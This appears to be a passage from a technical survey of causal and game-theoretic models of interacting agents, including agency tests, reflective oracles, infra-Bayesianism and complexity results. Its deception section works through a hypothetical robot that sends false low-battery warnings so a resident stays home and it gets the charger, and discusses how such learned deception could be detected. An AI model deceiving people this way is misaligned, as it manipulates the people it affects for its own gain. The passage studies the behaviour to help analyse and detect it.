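In this framework, an intervention is visible either to every player or to none. Real changes often fall between the two. A firm may change its hiring quotas without telling applicants, while an applicant conceals another job offer. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, allow each player to know about any subset of the changes. They start with four basic operations:

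- replacing the distribution of an ordinary variable, such as making the robot go this morning;
- replacing a mechanism, such as committing the robot to a policy of going every day;
- adding a variable, such as the app;
- removing a variable.

They prove that each of these is a valid causal intervention and that any causal intervention can be broken down into a combination of them. They also prove that an analyst can arrange any set of interventions in a sequence so that, at some point for each player, the game is exactly as that player believes it to be. The player chooses a policy at that point, and the analyst fixes the policy before continuing. The sequence can include reversing an earlier step.

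Suppose the manufacturer tells the resident that the robot will go every day, but doesn't change the robot or tell it about the message. In the sequence, the robot chooses its policy first. The analyst then sets the robot's policy to Go, lets the resident choose, and restores the original policy. The resident stays at home, the robot stays too, and each gets 0.4. A model in which interventions are visible to either all players or none can't represent this outcome as the result of the message.

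Mishra and colleagues give a similar example with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both prisoners normally betray each other and serve two years each. An outsider tells Alice, but not Bob, that both will go free if neither betrays the other. Alice now sees two possible equilibria and, if she picks between them at random, cooperates half the time. Bob still betrays her. The promised reward for cooperation therefore raises their combined sentence from 4 years to an average of 4.5.

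The same tools help with designing rules. Mishra and colleagues describe a demanding standard for interventions, which requires the worst equilibrium afterwards to be at least as good as the best one before. Suppose we apply this standard to the resident's payoff and fine the robot for each trip to the charger. A fine of 0.5 fails because the robot still gets 0.5 by going alone, so the equilibrium in which it goes every day survives. A fine of 0.7 passes because the robot then always does better by staying, and the resident gets 1. The fine works only if the robot accounts for it when choosing its policy. If a company pays the fine but never includes it in the robot's training, the robot's behavior does not change.

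An intervention on an ordinary variable can also change what a policy responds to. If every worker has to go to university, the firm has no reason to take account of the workers' policy, because a degree no longer carries information. Hiding degrees from the firm has the same effect. Mishra and colleagues define the smallest set of variables a designer must intervene on to remove such a dependence, whatever the payoffs are. This could help a designer who wants, for example, to ensure that an AI system has no incentive to adapt to the policy of the person checking its work.

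### Finding the agents

So far, the analyst has decided in advance which variables are decisions. This is easy for a robot and a resident, but harder for a thermostat or an AI system made of several separately trained parts. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test based on its definition of an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

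Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75 per cent of the time. It therefore finds the cheese 70 per cent of the time if it chooses right and 30 per cent if it chooses left. If an experimenter puts the cheese on the left in most trials, or makes the ice usually carry the mouse to the wrong side, a mouse that has learned about the change will choose left.

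The experimenter has to make two kinds of change. Moving the cheese in a single trial, after the mouse has finished learning, intervenes on an ordinary variable, and the mouse can't adapt to it. Moving the cheese in every trial intervenes on a mechanism. After this second change, the experimenter lets the mouse learn and observes its choices over many trials to see whether its policy has changed.

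Kenton and colleagues give three algorithms. The first uses experimental results to draw the causal graph, including the arrows between mechanisms. The second turns that graph into a game graph by identifying which variables are decisions and which are the objectives those decisions serve. The third converts a game graph back into the causal graph it implies, so a researcher can check a proposed model against experiments. They prove the algorithms correct under assumptions that include a reliable way to measure and set every variable.

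An experimenter could first install a second plug at the charger, so that both players get 1 when both go. If the robot had been staying away because the resident went every day, and now starts going, it passes the test for an agent.

A further experiment could show whose interests the robot serves. The resident's policy would stay fixed at Go, but charging alone would now ruin her bicycle, for a payoff of −1, while the collision payoffs would remain 0. A robot that cares only about its own payoff would still stay at home for 0.4. A robot that maximises the sum of their payoffs would go to the charger to block her, because the sum would then be 0 rather than 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. Under the original payoffs, both robots would stay at home, so observing them would not tell them apart.

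The test can mislead when a system's goal-directed behaviour comes from the process that created it. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat carries on as before, so it isn't an agent by this definition. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction for reinforcement learning, where the training process is an agent but the policy it produces usually isn't, because it is frozen and won't adapt.

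An analyst who tests only the deployed robot could therefore conclude that there is no agent to worry about, although training has made the robot very good at getting the charger. Kenton and colleagues recognise this and say the relevant system often includes the creation process. But including it makes the test harder to carry out, since the experimenter may have to retrain the robot for every change. A negative result is also ambiguous when the system could have adapted but never found out about the change. When testing a person, the experimenter can avoid this ambiguity by explaining what has changed.

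*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) takes another approach, based on whether a machine's internal states can consistently represent beliefs in a partially observable MDP that it is solving, regardless of how the machine came about. This avoids retraining, but even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted this way, with "actions" that have no effect on the real environment. For safety, a test based on how a system responds to changes seems more useful, even though it depends on the system's history.

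### Deception

In the earlier example, an app showed a false warning every day, and whether the company was deceiving the resident depended on its reasons. Ward and colleagues (2023) define deception as intentionally causing a false belief, and a causal game lets us check each part of that definition.

Suppose the robot can trigger the warning itself, and does so when its battery is full. The resident stays at home, and the robot takes the charger and gets 1 instead of the 0.4 it would get by staying.

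- **The belief is false.** The warning means that the battery is low, but the battery is full.
- **She holds the belief.** She acts as she would if she could see that the battery was low. If she could see that it was full, she would go.
- **The robot caused it.** With the policies and everything else about the morning held fixed, she would have gone if there had been no warning.
- **The robot did so intentionally.** If she were certain to stay at home anyway, sending the warning would gain the robot nothing. It sends the warning for the sake of its effect on her.

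The last condition separates this robot from one that sends a warning whenever its faulty sensor reads low. The second robot also gives her a false belief, but it does not deceive her, because it would send the warning even if she were certain to stay at home.

The analyst has to specify which belief is false. After the false warning, the resident is wrong about the battery but right that the robot will be at the charger. If the model included only her prediction of where the robot would go, it would not represent the deception.

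In the example with Alice and Bob, Alice's belief about the payoffs is true if the outsider has changed them and merely kept this from Bob, but false if the outsider reverses the change after speaking to her and before anyone acts. She behaves the same way in both cases, so an observer can't identify the deception from her behaviour alone.

Testing for intention raises the same difficulty as testing for agency. Suppose developers rewarded the robot in training whenever it got the charger, and it learned to send false warnings. If they freeze its policy and have the resident stay home every day, it may keep sending warnings even though they no longer serve any purpose. By the test above, it then looks like the robot with the faulty sensor. Retraining it in the new conditions could stop the warnings, especially if each one carries a small penalty. An analyst who wants to know whether false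 signals will appear in future systems should therefore also run the test on the training process.

As with the faulty app, false warnings work only until she finds out about them, because she can then change her policy. Representing what she thinks the robot knows about her discovery also requires belief hierarchies. Hammond and colleagues assume that all players know the distributions in the game, which amounts to a common prior. Mishra and colleagues use sequences that allow players to be wrong about the game but don't fully describe what each player believes about the others' beliefs.

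### Causing an outcome and being able to prevent it

After an accident involving several systems, people may want to know which of them was responsible. Researchers have used two kinds of formal model to decide this. In a causal model, a group is responsible for an outcome if its actions caused it. In a concurrent game structure, which maps how the players' simultaneous moves lead from one state to the next, a group is responsible if it had a strategy to prevent the outcome. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) connects the two by translating causal models into concurrent game structures.

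In one example, a human driver and a driving assistant jointly control a car. The assistant brakes when it receives a signal from an obstacle detector. A collision happens only if there is an obstacle and neither the driver nor the assistant brakes. One day there is an obstacle and the driver is distracted, but the detector sends its signal, the assistant brakes and there is no collision.

The translation treats the driver, the detector and the assistant as players. The order of causes determines the order of moves, so the driver and the detector move first and the assistant moves second. If each player has two choices, the game has one starting state, four states after the first moves and eight final states. In a special strategy profile, every player does what the causal model prescribes, given the moves so far.

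In the causal model, the detector's signal is a cause of the safe outcome, because without it the assistant would not have braked. In the translated game, the detector has a strategy that leads to a collision, which is to send no signal while the others follow the causal model. The same holds for the assistant's braking. Kerkhove and colleagues prove that this correspondence holds for all simple causes like these, where changing the group's actions would have changed the outcome. It applies only to groups with no unnecessary members, because the definition of a cause excludes such members. The detector and the assistant together are therefore not a cause, although they can also bring about a collision. For more complicated causes, some other variables must keep their actual values, or the players who control them must join the group.

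This translation can express what a group of players can bring about together, which the causal model alone doesn't represent directly. Existing methods for reasoning about strategies can also be applied to the result. But the translation has no payoffs, and it assumes that everyone outside the group keeps following the causal model. It is therefore better suited to a question about one accident than to deciding whether to remove the detector, since a driver who knew the detector was gone might watch the road more carefully. To predict that response, an analyst would need the driver's goals and an intervention that the driver can see. Kerkhove and colleagues mention adding utilities as a possible extension.

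### Instincts and hidden causes

All the players so far have chosen their actions deliberately. *Sequential Causal Games* (Maiti and Bareinboim, 2026) also models what players would do by instinct, and allows hidden factors to influence both that instinct and the payoffs. Standard stochastic games leave out these connections.

Suppose the robot always stays at home, and a power cut disables the charger on half the mornings. The resident doesn't know about the power cuts, but out of habit she goes to the charger whenever the hall light is on. In one house, the light works only when the charger does, and in another, it is on only during power cuts. Going to a dead charger is worth 0, and staying is worth 0.4 as before.

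| What she does | First house | Second house |
|---|---|---|
| Follows her habit | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Ignores her habit and always goes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ignores her habit and always stays | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Does the opposite of her habit | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Her habit serves her well in one house and badly in the other, but a model of deliberate choices that ignore the habit would be the same for both. Maiti and Bareinboim define three layers of action that correspond to Pearl's hierarchy. A player can follow its instinct, choose an action without regard to it, or notice the instinct and then decide whether to follow it. Against opponents with fixed policies, the third option can never do worse than the second, because the player can always ignore what it noticed.

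Their main example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which hidden circumstances, such as the strength of the evidence, affect both the prison sentences and the players' instincts. In one version, instincts are always right about the circumstances, and two players who follow them average a payoff of 0. In the other, instincts are always wrong, and two players who follow them average about −2.4. The two versions are identical for players who ignore their instincts. Tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's previous move, averages −1 against itself. Against an opponent who follows accurate instincts, it averages −3.56 while the opponent averages −0.08.

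When opponents can respond, the choice of layer becomes strategic. Maiti and Bareinboim therefore add a preliminary game in which each player chooses which layers to use. Each combination of choices gives the players the payoffs they would get at a Nash equilibrium of the original game restricted to those layers. A causal Nash equilibrium consists of an equilibrium of the preliminary game and an equilibrium of the restricted game it leads to. In such an equilibrium, a player can choose not to use some of its abilities and may benefit if this changes how others act, much as a driver in Chicken gains by tearing off the steering wheel.

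The definition treats the equilibrium payoff of each restricted game as a single number. In the charger game, the robot's equilibrium payoff could be 0.4 or 1, so the preliminary game would have no definite payoffs until the analyst chose an equilibrium. The new concept therefore still depends on solving the problem of equilibrium selection.

Maiti and Bareinboim also tested their approach on Kuhn poker, a simple three-card game, after adding body language that partly revealed each player's card. Players who could use their intuitions about these cues won steadily against players who followed the standard equilibrium strategy. This shows the information was valuable, but the standard players had no access to it. An analyst could represent much the same situation in a partially observable stochastic game by including a player's intuition among its observations, just as the resident in the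 power-cut example could look at the hall light. The causal version is more useful when the analyst needs to know what the players would do if they stopped and thought, or if something changed the hidden cause behind their habits.

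## Players who model each other

The players in an interactive POMDP reason about each other only down to a level that the analyst chooses. Without that limit, each player has to predict a player who is predicting it. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes two programs playing matching pennies, in which the matcher wins if the coins agree and the mismatcher wins if they differ. Each program has the other's source code and unlimited computing time. If each program tries to predict the other by running its code, every simulation starts another one, and neither program ever chooses heads or tails.

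A better method of prediction would not help. Suppose both programs are deterministic and both predict correctly. If the matcher is going to show heads, the mismatcher predicts this and shows tails. The matcher predicts that too, so it shows tails, which contradicts the assumption that it was going to show heads. Game theory usually avoids the problem by letting players randomise and assuming that they play an equilibrium, but this doesn't explain how they would reach one.

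### The grain-of-truth problem

Players might instead learn to predict each other from experience. A Bayesian player starts with a set of strategies the other player might be using, gives each a probability, updates these probabilities after every move and plays a best response. This works only if the other player's actual strategy is among those considered. If the other player is also Bayesian, its actual strategy is a best response to its own beliefs about the first.

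The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set of strategies for which this is possible. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, state it for a set of games G and a set of strategies P. Whichever game in G the players face, and whichever strategies in P the others use, two conditions must hold for each player:

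- the player's beliefs give positive probability to every event that actually has positive probability;
- some best response to those beliefs is itself in P.

Small solutions to the grain of truth problem are easy to find. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, let P contain every strategy that cooperates until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and defects from then on. Whatever probabilities a player assigns to these strategies, one of them is a best response. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that if tit-for-tat is added to P, the best response can lie outside the set.

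### What a grain of truth achieves

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, consider players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees everyone's moves and plays a best response to its beliefs. Those beliefs must meet the first condition above, absolute continuity. They meet it automatically if they give positive probability to the strategies the other players are actually using, which Kalai and Lehrer call having a grain of truth.

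They proved that for every ε > 0, play will almost surely, from some time on, closely resemble an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing its strategy. The players don't need to know each other's payoffs. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium play will resemble, so the robot and the resident might end up taking turns at the charger, or one of them might always give way.

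Absolute continuity requires more than considering every finite record of behaviour possible. Suppose the robot goes to the charger on a random 60 per cent of days, but the resident is certain that it goes on a random 50 per cent. She considers every finite record of its behaviour possible, but gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of 60 per cent. That frequency is almost certain to occur, and she never learns it. Miller and Sanchirico (1996) describe absolute continuity as agreement on which events are possible, and argue that its role in the proof casts doubt on the theorem's relevance.

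### Why prediction and optimal play conflict

*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) shows why being open-minded is not enough for players to meet the condition. The result concerns sets of strategies that are "neutral", which means, among other things, that the sets don't depend on the payoffs, treat both players alike and allow deterministic strategies. An example would be the set of all strategies below some limit of complexity. For many games, no beliefs let both players learn to predict every strategy in such a set and also have a best response inside it.

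The charger game shows why. Suppose the resident follows a deterministic rule from a neutral set. Since the set treats both players alike, the robot might be following the same rule. They would then make the same choice every day, either colliding or leaving the charger idle, and she would never get more than 0.4. If she had learned to predict the robot, she could do the opposite of her rule today, gaining at least 0.4 over following it, and then stay at home every day after, which would give her at least as much as the rule. So her rule is not a best response if she can predict every rule in the set.

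Allowing randomised rules doesn't remove the conflict. If a randomised strategy is a best response, so is every deterministic strategy it might turn out to follow, and Nachbar requires at least one of these to be in the set. If players optimise under his conditions, each chooses a strategy that the other was certain would not be played. He claims only that caution doesn't guarantee successful learning, not that learning must fail in that case.

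Norman (2022) replies in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that players need only learn to predict optimal play, not every strategy in the set. He shows that this is possible in an important class of games that includes coordination games. The charger game resembles coordination games because both players benefit from making opposite choices. In matching pennies only one player does, so his reply is less likely to apply there.

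### Computable opponents

Suppose P is the set of all strategies that a computer program can follow, which seems a natural choice. In repeated matching pennies, a Bayesian player B who gives positive probability to every opponent in P can't itself follow a deterministic program. If it did, someone could write an opponent that runs B's program on the moves so far and shows whichever side beats B's next move. That opponent would win every round. But B's prior includes it, so B would also learn to predict it and start winning, which is a contradiction.

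B's strategy therefore can't be a program. Randomising would not help, because once B can predict the opponent, one choice is strictly better. B can learn to predict any computable opponent, but the opponents it considers don't include B itself. If two such players meet, each gives zero probability to the other's actual strategy, so neither has a "grain of truth" about the other.

### Reflective oracles

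Giving the players more powerful computers recreates the problem at a higher level. A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that can tell whether any ordinary program will ever stop. A player with one could predict ordinary programs but not an opponent with the same device. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore define an oracle that can answer questions about programs that consult that same oracle.

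A question consists of a program M, which may use random numbers and call the oracle O, and a rational number p between 0 and 1. M must stop with probability 1 and return 0 or 1. The oracle says whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. It is reflective if, for all such questions,

Pr(M returns 1) > p implies O(M, p) = 1

Pr(M returns 1) < p implies O(M, p) = 0

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer either way or at random, with a fresh draw each time. It needs this freedom to handle a program that queries the oracle about whether its own output is more likely than not to be 1, and then returns the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered 1, the program would always return 0, and the answer would be wrong. Always answering 0 fails in the same way. If the oracle answers at random with equal probabilities, the program returns 1 exactly half the time,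 and both answers are allowed.

A fixed-point argument shows that consistent answers always exist. Take a finite list of n questions (Mᵢ, pᵢ) whose programs ask only questions on the list, with some limit on how often they ask. Let xᵢ be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to question i. Together, these numbers determine the probability fᵢ(x) that program Mᵢ returns 1, and fᵢ changes continuously with x. The allowed values of xᵢ are

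- only 1, if fᵢ(x) > pᵢ;
- only 0, if fᵢ(x) < pᵢ;
- anything from 0 to 1, if fᵢ(x) = pᵢ.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which Nash used to prove that equilibria exist, guarantees an x that lies within its own allowed values. The theorem requires the allowed values to form an unbroken range, but an oracle that could not randomise would have only 0 and 1 to choose from at the threshold. Fallenstein and colleagues reach the same result for finite lists by constructing a game whose Nash equilibria supply the answers. They also prove that one oracle can be reflective for all questions at once.

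### Matching pennies without the loop

In matching pennies, let the matcher show heads with probability m and the mismatcher with probability q. Heads then wins with probability q for the matcher, and with probability 1 − m for the mismatcher. Each player's program asks the oracle about a second program, which returns 1 with probability

(payoff expected from heads − payoff expected from tails + 1) / 2

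This is q for the matcher and 1 − m for the mismatcher. Each player asks whether its number is above 1/2, then shows heads if the answer is 1 and tails if it is 0.

The programs refer to each other, but neither has to run the other, because each makes one query to the oracle and stops. Let m and q be the probabilities that the matcher and the mismatcher show heads. If m were above 1/2, the mismatcher would always show tails, so the matcher would too, and m would be 0. If m were below 1/2, the mismatcher would always show heads, so the matcher would too, and m would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the oracle's answers are consistent only when m = q = 1/2, which is the game's Nash equilibrium. The oracle supplies the randomness.

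The same construction works for any finite game with rational payoffs. Every reflective oracle makes such players play a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium has an oracle that produces it. The charger game has three equilibria, so the choice of oracle determines which one is played. If the robot consults an oracle in which the resident gives way, and the resident consults one in which the robot gives way, both go to the charger every day and collide. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* makes the general objection that all agents must pick the same fixed point from an enormous number of possibilities.

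### Convergence in unknown games

Leike and colleagues use reflective oracles to solve the grain-of-truth problem for players who act repeatedly and learn. They extend the definition to programs that may never stop by letting the oracle assign the missing probability to one of the possible outputs. Every program with access to the oracle then describes an environment, and these environments include all computable ones.

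This set also contains the Bayesian average of its own members, and every environment in it has an optimal policy that a program can follow with the oracle's help. A Bayesian player that considers the whole set is therefore one of the opponents it considers. The earlier contradiction disappears because an opponent trying to do the opposite of B can predict B only through the oracle, whose answers may be random when B is indifferent between actions.

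Their main theorem on learning has the following conditions:

- The players have finitely many actions and observations, rewards between 0 and 1, and computable discounting.
- Programs with access to the same reflective oracle can compute the game and all the players' policies.
- Each policy is asymptotically optimal in mean, so in every environment in the set, the expected gap between its value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero.

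Then for every ε > 0, the probability that a given player's policy is within ε of a best response approaches 1 as time passes. The players don't have to know the rules of the game, or even that there are other players. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains the proofs for several agents.

The condition on optimality excludes many ordinary Bayesian players. Suppose the matcher repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the mismatcher always shows heads. The matcher wins two thirds of the rounds, although either player could win every round by adapting to the other. Leike and colleagues show that both can still be acting optimally given their beliefs, if each is nearly certain that departing from its routine would bring zero reward forever. Neither player ever tests this belief, so a grain of truth doesn't help them.

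Thompson sampling solves this problem by making players explore. A player samples an environment from its current beliefs, follows the optimal policy for that environment for a while, and then samples again. With suitable priors, this method meets the theorem's conditions.

Asymptotic optimality is a weak standard for safety because it compares a policy with the best that anyone could do from the present situation. A player that has done irreversible damage while exploring still meets the standard if it makes the best of what remains. The players also typically don't learn how the others would react to moves that nobody makes. The robot, for example, could converge to a best response without finding out whether the resident would give way.

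### Results from 2025

Leike and colleagues also claimed that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to Bayesian players with reflective oracles in a known repeated game, but they did not fully prove it. Wyeth and colleagues supply the proof. They construct a strategy ζ in P, the set of strategies computable with the oracle. For every strategy π in P, there is a constant c > 0 such that ζ gives any sequence of moves at least c times the probability that π gives it. A player that uses ζ as its model of each opponent therefore never rules out anything that an opponent in P might do.

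The best response to this model is also in P, so if all players reason this way, they meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, and play eventually comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues correct the earlier claim that each player has to know that the others are Bayesian.

This doesn't contradict Nachbar, because P doesn't meet his condition on deterministic strategies. Wyeth and colleagues describe a strategy that, on day t, queries the oracle for what the t-th program on a list of all programs would do, then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in P is on the list, so this strategy differs from each of them on at least one day. P therefore contains a randomised strategy with no deterministic counterpart in P.

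Wyeth and colleagues also answer an impossibility result about payoffs with small random disturbances. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only if heads and tails have exactly the same value, and a random disturbance almost never leaves them equal. They reply that their setting doesn't allow disturbances by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make the values exactly equal. This settles the mathematical question, but nothing in a real AI system keeps two values exactly equal.

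Their proofs assume that all players use the same oracle, and they find this hard to justify in the real world. They speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. The assumption seems to fit copies of one AI model better than a robot and a resident.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), by Meulemans and colleagues, describes players who are uncertain about their own future actions and predict them along with everything else, whereas standard theory treats a player's policy as separate from the world. When players predict themselves this way, a player's own choice can be evidence about what similar players will choose. Meulemans and colleagues report that this leads to new solution concepts and to forms of cooperation that players who treat themselves as separate from the world can't achieve.

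For example, suppose a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 4 if it alone defects and 0 if it alone cooperates. If it expects the other player to make the same choice as itself with probability 0.9, cooperating has an expected value of 2.7 and defecting 1.3, so it cooperates. A player that treats the other's policy as fixed always defects. But similarity doesn't always help. Two robots at the charger with the same expectation would value going at 0.1 and staying at 0.4, so both would stay away and the charger would go unused.

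Meulemans and colleagues also show that idealised players of this kind can form consistent predictions of each other, with no limit on the depth of their reasoning. They start from a Solomonoff prior, which covers all computable environments and favours those with short descriptions. No program can compute this prior exactly, so nobody could build such players, and the result serves only as a theoretical standard.

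Earlier work on self-prediction assumed without proof that a self-predicting player's strategy belongs to the set of strategies it considers. Wyeth and colleagues show that it does when the player has a reflective oracle. The shared-oracle assumption is also easier to accept in this setting, because a single player can use one oracle to model both itself and its surroundings.

### Infra-Bayesianism

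A player can use hypotheses that leave parts of the world unspecified, instead of enlarging the set of hypotheses until it contains the truth. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy and others, takes this approach. Her *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) is about a player who repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain payoffs. The hypotheses in the paper use credal sets, which are closed, convex sets of probability distributions. "Convex" means that a set contains every mixture of its members.

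The player judges an action by its lower expectation, the lowest expected payoff that any distribution in the set gives it, and chooses the action for which this is highest. If the robot believes only that the resident goes to the charger with a probability between 0.3 and 0.9, the lower expectation is 0.1 for going and 0.4 for staying, so it stays. (The full theory is slightly more general. In the finite version in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), each element of the set combines a probabilistic part with a constant offset.)

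This avoids the regress because the robot can learn something about the resident without modelling how she thinks. Suppose one of its hypotheses is that she never goes to the charger on even dates and might do anything on odd ones. If this is true, the robot can learn to go on even dates, when it gets 1, and stay at home on odd dates, when it gets 0.4, for an average of about 0.7. This works however complicated the resident's behaviour on odd dates is, even if it depends on her predictions of the robot.

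The drawback is a lower standard of success. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), the learner's performance is measured only against the worst-case value of the true hypothesis. If the resident stays home on odd dates too, the robot could get 1 every day but may get only 0.7, unless it also has a narrower hypothesis that covers this. If its only hypothesis is that she might do anything, it stays home forever and gets 0.4. The post *Fixed points in mortal population games* notes that securing only such a guaranteed minimum isn't very interesting, because a player can do it knowing only its own payoffs.

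*Infra-Bayesian haggling* argues for a stronger claim, that two infra-Bayesian players in a repeated game typically, though not always, reach a Pareto-optimal outcome. At the charger, such an outcome would rule out both daily collisions and an idle charger, but the resident could still end up always giving way. The claim rests on an argument about how such players would behave, whereas the results for reflective oracles are theorems. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a review of the theory, finds the approach plausible but calls the general guarantees that researchers can currently prove "pretty weak".

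### What an analyst can compute

Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means a program can produce a series of approximations that converge to such an oracle but can't compute how close each one is. Their program builds a table of approximate answers, adding one question at a time. It checks each table by running the programs that the questions are about for a limited number of steps, and backtracks when it finds an inconsistency. At stage k, the table gives each of the first k questions one of 2ᵏ + 1 possible answers. For ten questions there are about 10³⁰ possible tables, although the search doesn't have to visit them all.

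The convergence theorems also don't specify how long convergence takes. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first 22 days account for about 90 per cent of the weight a player gives to the whole future. A guarantee that begins on some unknown later day does little to limit the harm the players might do before then.

An analyst can still use the theory to look for a specific weakness. If an AI system assumes that the people around it follow fixed habits, but those people are learning about the system, its model leaves out how they actually behave. The analyst can check for this without solving a game, by comparing the system's forecasts with what people do. Errors that persist after a long period of interaction suggest that the system has no grain of truth. Accurate forecasts are less informative because they cover only situations that have occurred, like the record of mornings when the robot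 stayed at home.

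## What richer models cost to analyse

Every addition described so far makes a model harder to analyse. Players with reflective oracles are the extreme case, because no program can compute exactly what they do. Finite games also become hard to analyse quickly, because the number of states multiplies with each added player. One player in the 31-cell maze from the gridworld experiments gives 31 states. Two players who can share a cell give 31² = 961, and ten give 31¹⁰, or about 8 × 10¹⁴.

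The number of joint actions also multiplies with each added player. If each player can stay put or move in four directions, two players have 25 joint actions and ten have 9,765,625. A transition function needs a probability distribution for every combination of a state and a joint action, which means 155 distributions for one player, 24,025 for two and about 8 × 10²¹ for ten. Garrido-Merchán points out that an algorithm can therefore be fast relative to the size of the model and still be useless, because the model is too large to write down.

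Partial observation adds a different kind of growth, in the number of possible policies. A player with two actions and two possible observations has 4ʰ possible histories after h steps, and a deterministic policy must choose an action for each history. That gives about 2 million policies for a three-step problem and more than 10¹⁰² for a five-step one. With two such players, the three-step problem has over 4 trillion pairs of policies.

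### How hard each model is to solve

Computer scientists sort problems into classes by how the work grows with the size of the input, here the full description of the model. Four classes matter for these models:

- **Polynomial time.** The running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. These problems count as tractable.
- **PSPACE.** A computer can solve these problems with a polynomial amount of memory, but the hardest of them seem to need exponential time.
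- **NEXP.** A computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time but may need far longer to find one. The hardest of these problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.
- **PPAD.** A solution certainly exists, for the same reason that a path with a beginning must also have an end, but the path may run through exponentially many points. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the hardest of these problems, and most researchers doubt that there is one.

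A problem is "hard" for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and "complete" if it also belongs to the class.

| Problem | Conditions | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy in an MDP | Discounted, or with a finite horizon as in the next row | Polynomial time |
| Optimal policy in a POMDP | Finite horizon, shorter than the number of states | PSPACE-complete |
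| Best joint policy for two or more players with a shared reward and separate observations | Same horizon | NEXP-complete |
| Nash equilibrium of a constant-sum matrix game | Two players, one round | Polynomial time, by linear programming |
| Nash equilibrium of a matrix game with any payoffs | Two players, one round | PPAD-complete |
| Approximate stationary Nash equilibrium of a stochastic game with any payoffs | Discounted, everyone sees the state | PPAD-complete |

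Stationary policies depend only on the current state, not on the time step. The difficulty also depends on the horizon. With an infinite horizon, the POMDP problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer every case.

These results describe the worst case, so a particular model may be much easier. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, identify classes of cooperative problems whose difficulty ranges from polynomial time up to NEXP. Garrido-Merchán reports that if the players affect each other only through a joint reward, and each sees its own part of the state fully, the problem drops to NP-complete. (NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time.)

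### Two different sources of difficulty

Separate observations make planning hard even if the players share the same goal. A single player in a POMDP can plan from a belief that summarises its history, but two players with private observations have no common belief to plan from, so a planner must choose their whole policies together.

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013; first published in 2000) prove the NEXP result in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* by turning a tiling puzzle into a cooperative game. The puzzle is to cover an n × n floor with tiles of a few types, given rules about which types can be neighbours and which type goes in the top left corner. The game picks two squares at random and reveals one to each player, bit by bit. Each player then names a tile for their square. They receive 0 if the two tiles could belong to one correctly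 covered floor and −1 if not. For example, players given the same square must name the same tile to receive 0.

The players can be certain of receiving 0 only if their answers fit together for every pair of squares, which requires both to follow the same correct tiling of the whole floor. On a floor of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, the game takes about 40 steps and has a compact model, but each player's policy has to give an answer for more than a million squares. If both players could see both squares, they would only need to find two tiles that fit each other.

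Garrido-Merchán notes that sharing every observation would turn the problem back into an ordinary POMDP. But Goldman and Zilberstein found that adding communication did not lower the worst-case difficulty of any class they studied. Sharing seems to make the problem easier only when it is complete and carries no penalty.

Differing goals make a model harder to analyse even if every player sees everything. In a constant-sum game, a player can look for the policy with the best guaranteed payoff and ignore what the opponent is thinking. In matching pennies, for example, let p be the probability that the matcher shows heads and v the matcher's guaranteed chance of winning. A linear program finds the largest v subject to p ≥ v (in case the mismatcher shows heads) and 1 − p ≥ v (in case of tails). The solution is p = v = 1/2.

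The same approach extends to two-player zero-sum stochastic games. A computer repeatedly updates the value of every state by solving a small matrix game at that state, and each sweep multiplies the remaining error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 44 sweeps are enough to cut the error by a factor of 100. With γ = 0.99, the same reduction takes about 460 sweeps.

Outside two-player zero-sum games, the payoffs each player can guarantee don't determine an equilibrium, so the computer has to find policies that are best responses to each other. A proposed equilibrium is still easy to check if everyone sees the state, because the analyst only has to solve one MDP for each player. When players have separate observations, just writing down the proposed policies can take exponential space.

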